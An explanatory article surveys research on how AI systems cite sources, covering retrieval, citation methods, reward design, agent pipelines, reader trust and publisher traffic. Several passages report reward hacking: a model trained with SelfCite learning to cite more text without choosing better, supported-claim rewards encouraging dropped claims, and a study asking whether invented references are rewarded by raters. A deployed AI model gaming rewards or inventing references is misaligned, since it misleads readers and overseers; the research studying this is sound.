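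Part of this variation arises before the model chooses what to cite. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sent to the browser between March and July 2026. They ran 80 questions 20 times each with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. The pages that ChatGPT found in two runs of the same question had an average overlap of only about 0.3.

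| Version of ChatGPT | Searches per answer | Pages found | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking found about three times as many pages as GPT-5.5 Instant but cited only slightly more. The four versions were not all asked the same questions, so the comparison is rough. The count of cited pages also includes some that ChatGPT grouped under a visible source but did not display separately.

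Pages were more likely to be cited if they appeared in many runs or if the search returned a longer extract from them. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 16.9% of the extracts from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with 1.9% of those from uncited pages. A longer extract may give the model more information to use. The search language also limits which pages the model can choose from. When the question was in Chinese, GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in about 70% of runs.

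A model does not always read every page that a search finds. Strauss and colleagues tried to count only relevant pages that a system had visited, and their June 2025 abstract reports that Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten per question and cited three or four. Answers from Gemini or Sonar left about three relevant websites uncited on average. The figure for GPT-4o was much smaller, but they attribute this to OpenAI's logs, which included only some of the pages.

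An uncited page may repeat what a cited one contains, in which case the reader loses nothing, although the uncited page's publisher gets no credit. Other uncited pages may contradict the answer, and Nakano and colleagues' warning about cherry-picking concerns these pages. To learn how common they are, someone would have to read the uncited pages and compare them with the answer, not just count them.

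## What makes a model's citations more accurate?

No single method prevents every kind of citation error. A system can choose its sources before, while or after it writes an answer. The timing affects how often the sources support the text and how much computation the answer takes. In several experiments, though, search quality and how much of each page the model received made a bigger difference.

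### After writing: find evidence, then revise

RARR, the system that Gao and colleagues compared with LaMDA's research step, takes text that any model has written, looks for evidence and corrects what the evidence contradicts. It relies on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and a few worked examples in the prompt:

1. PaLM reads the text and writes questions about everything in it that may need checking.
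2. RARR puts each question to Google Search, cuts the top five pages into extracts of four sentences and keeps the most relevant extract.
3. PaLM compares the text with each extract. If they imply different answers to the question, it edits the text as lightly as it can.
4. RARR attaches up to five extracts as evidence.

One worked example starts with the claim that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives the interval as two hours, and the edit changes only that figure.

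RARR's revisions raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4% for PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, and from 13.2% to 28.3% for LaMDA's replies. Most sentences still lacked full support, partly because RARR tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence for it. Some of these claims need no source, but others are hallucinations that it should delete.

Poor evidence can lead RARR to make correct text wrong. It changed the network that first aired the series *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but left in the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

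The wording of the search also matters, because a system that searches for its own claims is likely to find pages that agree with them. When Gao and colleagues searched for a full sentence stating that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that repeated the claim. When they searched for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

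Sometimes a system already has the documents and only needs to match them to a finished answer. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) has a model write a program that would rebuild the answer from the source sentences, and cites the sentences the program uses. Its F₁ score for individual sentences was 47.4, compared with 7.8 for asking a model to add the citations. The program shows one way to derive the answer from the documents, which may not be how the model produced it.

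### While writing: one pass or two?

A model that cites while it writes adds a marker after each statement, so it needs only one pass. *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that this is efficient but depends on how well the model follows its citation instructions. Adding citations afterwards takes a second stage, but it also works with models that haven't been trained to cite.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, almost entirely with Llama 3.1 8B. Their main measure, correctness, is an F₁ score that counts a citation as right only if it matches the dataset's own list. These are the results for the versions with ordinary retrieval:

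| Dataset | Correctness, citing during / after (%) | Coverage, during / after (%) | Seconds per answer, during / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 31.9 / 34.0 | 34.0 / 62.0 | 6.5 / 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 / 9.3 | 57.7 / 78.0 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 / 27.2 | 80.2 / 81.4 | 4.1 / 10.1 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9 / 67.1 | 70.2 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 2.8 |

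Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing for most high-stakes uses, because it covers more of the listed sources. But they define coverage in almost the same words as recall and report very different values for the two, so it is hard to tell what the higher coverage means. Citing while writing scored higher on correctness on three of the four datasets. They also describe citing while writing as slower, but this is true mainly of one elaborate method, which took about 17 seconds per answer on two datasets. With ordinary retrieval, citing after writing was slower on three of the four.

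Retrieval usually mattered more than whether the model cited while writing or afterwards. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citations made while writing from 27.2% to 76.9%. The one exception was on ALCE, where the system that cited afterwards scored 88.1% without retrieval and 34.0% with it. This odd result is a reason to be wary of the ALCE figures.

### Before writing: choose the passages first

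In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built a system that selects its evidence before it writes, the reverse of the usual order. It picks out short relevant passages from the documents, groups the ones that belong in the same sentence, and then writes one sentence from each group, citing the passages in that group. A program looks up each passage in the documents and discards any that it can't find word for word.

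With Google's Gemini as the model, they compared this with a standard method in which the model writes and cites whole documents in one pass. Raters judged how many sentences had full support, and the researchers timed them:

| Task | Method | Sentences supported (%) | Cited text per sentence (tokens) | Time to check an answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Whole documents | 87.6 | 2,153 | 59 |
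| Answering questions | Passages first | 94.4 | 48 | 35 |
| Summarising | Whole documents | 89.3 | 844 | 47 |
| Summarising | Passages first | 79.9 | 75 | 22 |

The result for questions is impressive because a long document is more likely than a short passage to contain the needed support. In summaries, choosing passages first led to more unsupported sentences. The model still had access to the text around the passages and sometimes added details from it. Of 109 sentences that raters rejected, about 42% had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence as the passage or in the next one. Extending the passages to full sentences improved scores on an automatic measure of support.

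The answers were as fluent as before and nearly as helpful, scoring 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.7. However, the system needs more computation because it calls the model several times for each answer, and a bad choice of passages at the start can spoil every later step.

### What an exact quote guarantees

GopherCite kept its quotes exact by limiting which tokens the model could write. Newer tools have a program copy the quotes instead. An early example was Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting", which Willison describes as a great idea that took complex code to build. In January 2025 Anthropic added a similar feature to its Claude API. A developer supplies documents with a question, and Claude's answer includes the exact passages it cites.

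Anthropic's citations feature guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents, according to its documentation, *Citations*. This rules out invented quotes and documents, but a cited passage may still not support the claim beside it. For example, a system could cite the exact sentence "The drug reduced symptoms in mice" for the claim that the drug works in people.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) goes further and promises references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". Such citations would be faithful, which extracting the text exactly does not ensure.

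An exact quote may not fully support the statement it is cited for. In an early test, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (*SelfCite*, 2025) ran the feature with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LongBench-Cite, where GPT-4o judged the citations. Its average F₁ of 81.3 was the best of any system they tested. Precision was above 94% on four of the five sets of questions, so the cited passages were usually relevant. But recall was as low as 61.2% on one set, where many statements lacked full support. Claude has improved a good deal since then, so the scores are out of date, but the feature still doesn't guarantee that a quote is sufficient evidence.

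### SelfCite: a reward from the model's own probabilities

Chuang and colleagues' own system, SelfCite, trains a model to cite better without raters or a judge. It uses the same principle as ContextCite, which removes text to see whether the answer becomes less likely. Let $r$ be a statement in the answer, $C$ all the text the model received and $E$ the sentences it cites for that statement. The first quantity is how far the statement's probability falls when the cited sentences are missing:

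$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \text{ without } E)$$

A large drop means that the model needed those sentences. The other quantity is how well the probability holds up when the model sees nothing else:

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

A value near zero or above means that the cited sentences are enough by themselves. Adding the two cancels $\log p(r \mid C)$ and leaves the reward:

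$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \text{ without } E)$$

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.50 given all the documents, 0.05 without the cited sentence and 0.40 given only that sentence. The drop is 2.30, the hold is −0.22 and the reward is their sum, 2.08. If the model instead cites an irrelevant sentence, removing it leaves the probability at 0.50, so the drop is zero. If the statement's probability is only 0.04 given the irrelevant sentence alone, the hold is −2.53, and so is the reward.

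The formula doesn't penalise unnecessary citations. If the model cites every sentence, and the statement has a probability of 0.04 with no documents, the reward is log(0.50/0.04), or 2.53, which is higher than the reward for citing only the correct sentence. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude citations of more than 384 tokens, unless they consist of one long sentence.

The reward improved citations in two ways, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite. In reranking, the system samples ten sets of citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the answer unchanged. This raised the average F₁ on LongBench-Cite from 73.8 to 77.5. In training, the model learned from 2,000 examples to prefer the improved citations to its original ones, which raised the score to 77.9 without the need to sample several sets for each statement.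 Doing both gave 79.1, close to the score of Claude, a far larger model. The training had hardly any effect on whether the answers were correct.

The loophole reappeared in training because the improved citations were slightly longer than the originals. On one dataset, a model trained on the raw pairs learned to cite more text without choosing it better, and its F₁ fell from 64.1 to 60.5. To counter this, the researchers padded the shorter citations in the training pairs with random nearby sentences, so that the model could no longer use length to identify the better citation. F₁ then rose to 71.5. With 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, it fell back to 64.4 and the citations grew longer again.

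The reward measures how the text affects the model, so it favours faithful citations. But like ContextCite's scores, it may not show whether the model had already learned a fact in training, and it can favour a sentence that the model misread.

### Rewarding support in reinforcement learning

Developers of deep research agents more often have a second model judge whether the cited text supports each claim. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward based on these judgments. A program splits a report into claims and collects the retrieved text that each one cites. The judge gives a cited claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim with no citation gets 1 point if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does. The reward also depends on precision and on the share of citations that point to something the agent retrieved.

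*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines the parts as

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \times F_1 + 0.4 \times R_{\text{format}}$$

A report with perfectly formed citations that support nothing would still earn 0.4. The judge's instructions are also lenient, since a statement can count as fully supported if the source backs "most information" in it. A model trained this way could get full marks for a sentence with one invented detail, which a stricter audit would catch.

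*FineRef* (2026) rewards a model for correcting its own citations. The model writes an answer with citations, classifies the errors in them and tries again. It earns points for classifying the errors correctly, for the quality of both attempts and for the improvement between them. These separate rewards give the model more specific feedback than a single score for the finished answer.

Any reward based on the share of supported claims can encourage a model to leave out claims it can't support. A report with six supported claims out of ten scores 60%, and deleting the other four raises the score to 100% without adding any information. Developers therefore have to reward completeness as well.

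### Citing the training data

All of these methods cite documents that are available to the system when it answers. Citing the training documents from which a model learned a fact is harder. Metzler and colleagues proposed that models learn document identifiers, but thousands of documents may state the same fact, and a model can produce the wrong identifier as easily as it can produce the wrong date.

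So far, citing from memory has worked only in narrow fields such as Thai law, so finding the source again with a search is more practical. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to do this for scientific papers. The model reads a passage in which an author cited a paper, and has five actions to search, read and choose a paper itself. It makes eight attempts at each passage, and training reinforces those that end with the paper the author cited. This target is convenient because it requires no judge, but it treats an equally good source as wrong.

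### Where research agents lose the evidence

A research agent often consists of several models that pass text to one another. A searcher extracts or summarises pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* checks each of them against the text it received. This separates mistakes a stage made itself from those it inherited. The paper tested three open-source systems on 20 questions, with these shares of faulty output:

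| Stage | AI-Q (%) | MS-Agent (%) | TrajectoryKit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's extracts | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

The stages that handled one page at a time did best. AI-Q's summaries, which combine several pages, were much worse than the other two systems' single-page summaries. The judge used for these figures chose the same label as people for 38 of 50 sentences, so small differences between stages mean little.

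The paper also traced unsupported sentences in the final reports to their origin, and attributed 84.7% of those in AI-Q to the orchestrator. This figure may overstate the orchestrator's role, because the tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher and the orchestrator both made a mistake, only the orchestrator's is counted.

The right remedy depends on the kind of mistake. In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors were in the citations rather than the content, such as leaving out a source named in its notes. MS-Agent's orchestrator sometimes cited a note's internal number instead of a web page, which is a programming problem that better search or a better model would not fix. In TrajectoryKit, which used a small model throughout, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a page that didn't contain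 it. A more capable model would probably help most there, although the paper did not test this.

Two simple changes to AI-Q were tested on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages they cited, so that the orchestrator worked from original text. The other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either change, but the standard errors were around 4 points, so chance could explain the gain. There is somewhat stronger evidence that the extracts improved precision, which rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports.

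Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, separated the effects of searching and reading. He gave a small model running on a laptop 63 research questions, each based on a published paper, and treated that paper's citations as the right sources. The model saw between 400 and 1,500 characters of each source. In half of the runs it had to search for sources itself, and in the other half he gave it the right papers.

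| Sources | Characters shown | Cited claims supported (%) | Right papers cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 58.1 | 39.6 |
| Right papers supplied | 400 | 36.7 | 62.5 |
| Right papers supplied | 1,500 | 58.0 | 60.4 |

Showing the model more of each source made its claims better supported, but only supplying better sources made it cite more of the right papers. When it saw 1,500 characters of each source, the model supported its claims equally well whichever sources it had, so it can score highly on support even when its search is poor. The longer extracts added only about 235 tokens to the output when the model used its own search.

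Onweller and colleagues found that support fell as agents ran more searches, but they increased the number of sources, while Chaganti showed the model more of each one. The two findings could both hold, since a model may well benefit from reading a few pages more fully and still lose track of dozens. The benefit of showing more of each page probably has a limit, because Chaganti cites earlier work in which full pages led to worse citations than short, curated extracts.

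### Checking links before the reader sees them

Invented links are the easiest failure to fix automatically. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that requests a web address and, if the page is missing, looks for it in the Wayback Machine. It then labels the link as working, dead, probably invented or impossible to classify. They gave three models this tool to use while answering 435 questions, so that each could replace bad links before finishing.

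| Model | Broken links without the tool (%) | With the tool (%) | Average rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

The improvement is large, but the final rates of broken links are probably underestimates. The program could not classify 10 to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. In Claude's answers, 20.2% of the links were unclassified, so if the same share of those were dead, another 2.2% of all its links were broken.

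The model also has to act on the warning. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had rejected, in some cases for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links didn't work. A developer could avoid this by having a program remove broken links, or by letting the model cite only pages it has visited, as Rao and colleagues suggest. Neither measure would prevent the model from citing a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim.

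### Leaving out what has no support

GopherCite could decline to answer a question when its best answer scored too low. A system writing a long report can instead leave out individual claims. RARR rarely does this, but AI-Q's orchestrator is instructed to.

Chaganti tested three repairs on shorter reports: deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them and attaching other sources. All three raised the share of supported claims by about the same amount. But the reports then cited a smaller share of the right papers, so the product of the two shares stayed near 0.19, the same as with no repair. Deleting claims made the reports more reliable but less complete, the same trade-off as with GopherCite. Unlike these repairs, a better search can supply missing evidence.

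Training may also discourage models from abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that an invented reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check it, so training on such ratings may reward models for inventing references. The study is designed to compare versions of the same model from successive stages of training, using questions about obscure but real works and questions that have no answer. A model that invents references only because it can't find the right one should behave similarly on both, since it can produce a correct reference for neither. If invented references become more common after training on preferences, better search alone won't fix the problem, and developers will have to check that references exist before rewarding an answer for including them.

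## Do citations help the people who read the answers?

Few readers check an AI answer by opening the sources it cites. In experiments, sources help people reject some wrong answers. They also raise trust a little, even when the links are broken or irrelevant.

### How often people open the sources

In March 2025, people who saw an AI summary above their Google results clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when Google showed no summary. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of those without. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults and later repeated their 68,879 searches to see which produced a summary.

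The 1% is approximate because Pew repeated the searches in April, when some summaries may have changed, and recorded no more than three links from each summary. The gap between 8% and 15% also doesn't prove that summaries make people click less, because Google shows them much more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words, and someone who types just a company's name usually wants to visit its website.

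Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed an extension in their desktop Chrome browsers for two weeks. In one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of these people noticed no change or weren't sure. When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, while people whose extension had hidden it made 0.61:

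$$1 - \frac{0.38}{0.61} \approx 38\%$$

PPC Land reports that a June 2026 revision of the paper puts the reduction at 39.8%. Both figures apply only to searches that triggered an overview, about 42% of the total. Across all searches, people made 0.52 clicks with overviews and 0.64 without them, a drop of 19%.

The count covers every link on the page except advertisements, so it combines clicks on the overview's sources with clicks on ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that citations in overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks. If they mean clicks on pages with an overview, 100 such searches led to about 3 clicks on cited sources and 35 on other results, compared with 61 clicks per 100 searches without an overview. Clicks on other results would then have fallen by about 43%.

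Readers may have good reason not to click, such as when the question is trivial or they recognise the publisher. People check more often when they have to judge an answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate answers to their own questions, and they checked the citations on 9.8% of the answers that had any. Checking meant only holding the mouse over a number to see a web address. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave people difficult questions with a chatbot's answers. They opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that came with sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened any.

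### Do citations make people too trusting?

Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. Later research supports the warning, although the effect may be small.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 303 people each typed ten questions and rated their trust in GPT-4's short answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. The citations were either pages that a Google search found for the answer or pages taken at random from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random ones raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations had no clear advantage over one. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

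In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated their trust in each on a 7-point scale. Everyone saw the same text, but only some people saw it with references. References raised trust by 0.09 points, a small effect given that different people's ratings of the same answer typically varied by more than a point.

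In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken or irrelevant one for some of the participants. Trust did not change significantly. The other references still worked, so this shows that people overlook a single bad link, but not that they would accept an answer with only bad links. That difference may explain why bad citations had an effect in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where all of an answer's citations were random.

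One of Google's answers was wrong before the researchers changed anything. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer included increasing spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer too.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied which answers people prefer. Visitors to a website put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks, and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 of the conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation went with winning, using the same type of formula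 that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in irrelevant citations gives a chance of winning of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.27}} \approx 57\%$$

The result for supporting citations is also about 57%. A unit is a step on the researchers' normalised scale, not one citation. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

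These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. Voters liked longer answers, for example, and a longer answer has room for more citations of every kind. Voters also paid some attention to sources, since answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, possibly because its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news. Even so, a developer who trained a model on such votes could reward irrelevant citations almost as much as sound ones.

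### When sources help people catch errors

Trust ratings don't show whether people end up with the right answer. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy using two-choice questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. One was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (about half does). For each of eight questions, participants saw a response from a fictional chatbot before answering. The chatbot was right half of the time, and its response could include an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

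| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Explanations made them accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The last two rows are closer to everyday use because most chatbots explain their answers. In those rows, sources helped people reject about 6 more wrong answers in every hundred.

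People still did badly with sources. On average across the two columns, they got 52.6% of questions right with sources and 44.5% with the answer alone, while tossing a coin would have given 50%. The questions were unusually misleading, so people would probably do better on ordinary ones. But these participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers even when the evidence was one click away.

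Opening a source helped, though less than one might expect. People who opened one rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were none. They also spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1. They chose whether to click, so other differences between people or questions may explain part of the gap. The links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages. Today's systems don't always link to such pages, and a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake would seem to confirm it.

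These figures suggest why so few people check. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and opening a source raises the chance of rejecting a wrong answer by 13 percentage points. The chance that any one check catches an error is then

$$0.10 \times 0.13 = 0.013$$

A reader would have to spend well over an hour checking about 77 answers to catch one extra mistake. That is a poor use of time for trivia but may be sensible for questions about medicine or money.

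Sources can also discourage people from checking for mistakes in other ways. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources lowered the share of participants who said they were likely to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%. Participants' confidence in the answer they submitted rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a 7-point scale. Some of that confidence was justified, because some participants had rejected the wrong answer, but most had accepted it.

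### How much work each kind of citation leaves

The numbered citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave readers little to check. A reader can sometimes tell from a web address that a page is about something else, but not whether it supports the claim. With an ordinary link, the reader has to open the page and find the relevant part, which is slow when an answer has many sources. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit of health questions, overviews with citations had 8.5 on average. At a minute per page, checking them all would take more than eight minutes, while reading the overview takes little more than one. Checking the 113 links in a typical report from Gemini's deep research agent would take almost two hours at that rate.

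A link to the exact passage saves the reader from searching the page. In a study by Slobodkin and colleagues, raters checked answers much faster when the citations pointed to short passages rather than whole documents. The raters had to check every answer, however, so the study doesn't show whether precise citations would lead more readers to check.

A visible quote, like GopherCite's, lets readers compare the claim with the evidence without clicking. More readers would probably look at the evidence this way, though Kim, Ding, Li and their colleagues tested links, not quotes. But a quote can leave out a qualification in the source's next sentence. Adding a link to the quote's place on the page would let cautious readers check the context.

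Warning readers where the support is weak requires the least effort from them. Li and Aral tested this by highlighting statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if other web pages contradicted them. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than references had raised it. Trust was a further 0.34 points lower when people saw only the orange highlights than when they saw both colours.

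People should be more doubtful about a statement when there is evidence against it, though Li and Aral present the loss of trust as a problem for designers. Ideally, people would doubt the orange statements and still believe the green ones, but the experiment can't show whether they did because they rated each answer as a whole. They spent about five seconds less on each answer when it had highlights, so some may have relied on the colours instead of thinking about the text.

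Automatic warnings would also sometimes be wrong. If Agnoli and colleagues' checking model had put a warning on every statement it rejected in their sample of 100, readers would have seen 46 warnings, and 16 of them, about a third, would have been false alarms. Only three unsupported statements would have had no warning, but the false alarms might soon have led readers to ignore the warnings.

Readers can catch some errors without any source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. The response about Brazil, for example, was "yes", followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the responses contradicted themselves, so the choice of questions may account for some of the difference. But a program could look for contradictions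 and point them out, with almost no effort from the reader.

None of these designs helps when an answer has no citations. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's overviews had no citations for 17.6% of high-risk health questions, such as those about possible emergencies, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones. Complexity doesn't explain the difference, because a larger share of the low-risk questions were complex (86% against 77%). Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment said they treated missing sources as a warning sign. But they had just seen other responses with sources, and someone who reads a single overview may not notice the missing links.

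### What publishers gain and lose

A citation credits the publisher and may bring in readers who would not otherwise have found the page. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, almost 30% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. But if the estimate of 3 clicks on cited sources per hundred searches is roughly right, several publishers have to share those clicks, which are far fewer than the 26 that other results lost.

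At least 50.6% of the cited pages carry display advertising, so a lost visit often means lost income. Google's advertisements still appear beside the overviews, and Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people clicked on them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also collects estimates of the overall effect on visits. One study found that overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. In a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body, publishers reported a median fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier.

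Some websites report far larger losses. The music site Stereogum blamed overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These cases are weaker evidence than the experiment, since a website can also lose visitors when Google changes its rankings or readers lose interest.

Google says that overviews appear where they add something to ordinary results, and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested the second claim by measuring how long people stayed on the websites they visited and how often they left immediately. They report no difference between people who saw overviews and people who didn't. That counts against Google's claim, since people who still clicked despite an overview should have been more interested.

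The experiment also found no sign that overviews improved the search experience. Both groups gave Google's search the same average rating, 4.0 out of 5, and found it equally easy to get information. This is weaker evidence, because a general rating after two weeks may be too crude to reflect a small convenience, such as saving a few seconds on some searches.

Regulators have begun to respond. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google can use their content in AI Overviews. The European Commission is also examining AI Overviews, and American courts in antitrust proceedings have acknowledged harm to publishers.

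Agarwal and Sen welcome the British proposal but doubt that it would bring back many visits. A publisher that opts out loses its citation, while Google can still show an overview based on other websites, and that overview still draws clicks away from the results below. Publishers also don't know whether opting out would eventually lower their ranking in those results. If enough good publishers withheld their pages, the overviews would have to rely on worse sources, which would hurt both Google and readers.

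Google could also pay for each citation or license the content, but large publishers would probably negotiate better terms than small ones. Payments don't replace direct contact with readers, some of whom become subscribers. Paying per citation would at least reward publishers for pages that people read about but never visit.

Agarwal and Sen also suggest redesigning the results page with more prominent links to sources. The position of the overview may matter too. Hiding overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% appeared, raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, but hiding those lower down made no difference. However, Google decides where each overview goes, so the searches with lower overviews may have been of a different kind. Researchers would have to vary the position at random to find out whether moving overviews down the page would restore visits.
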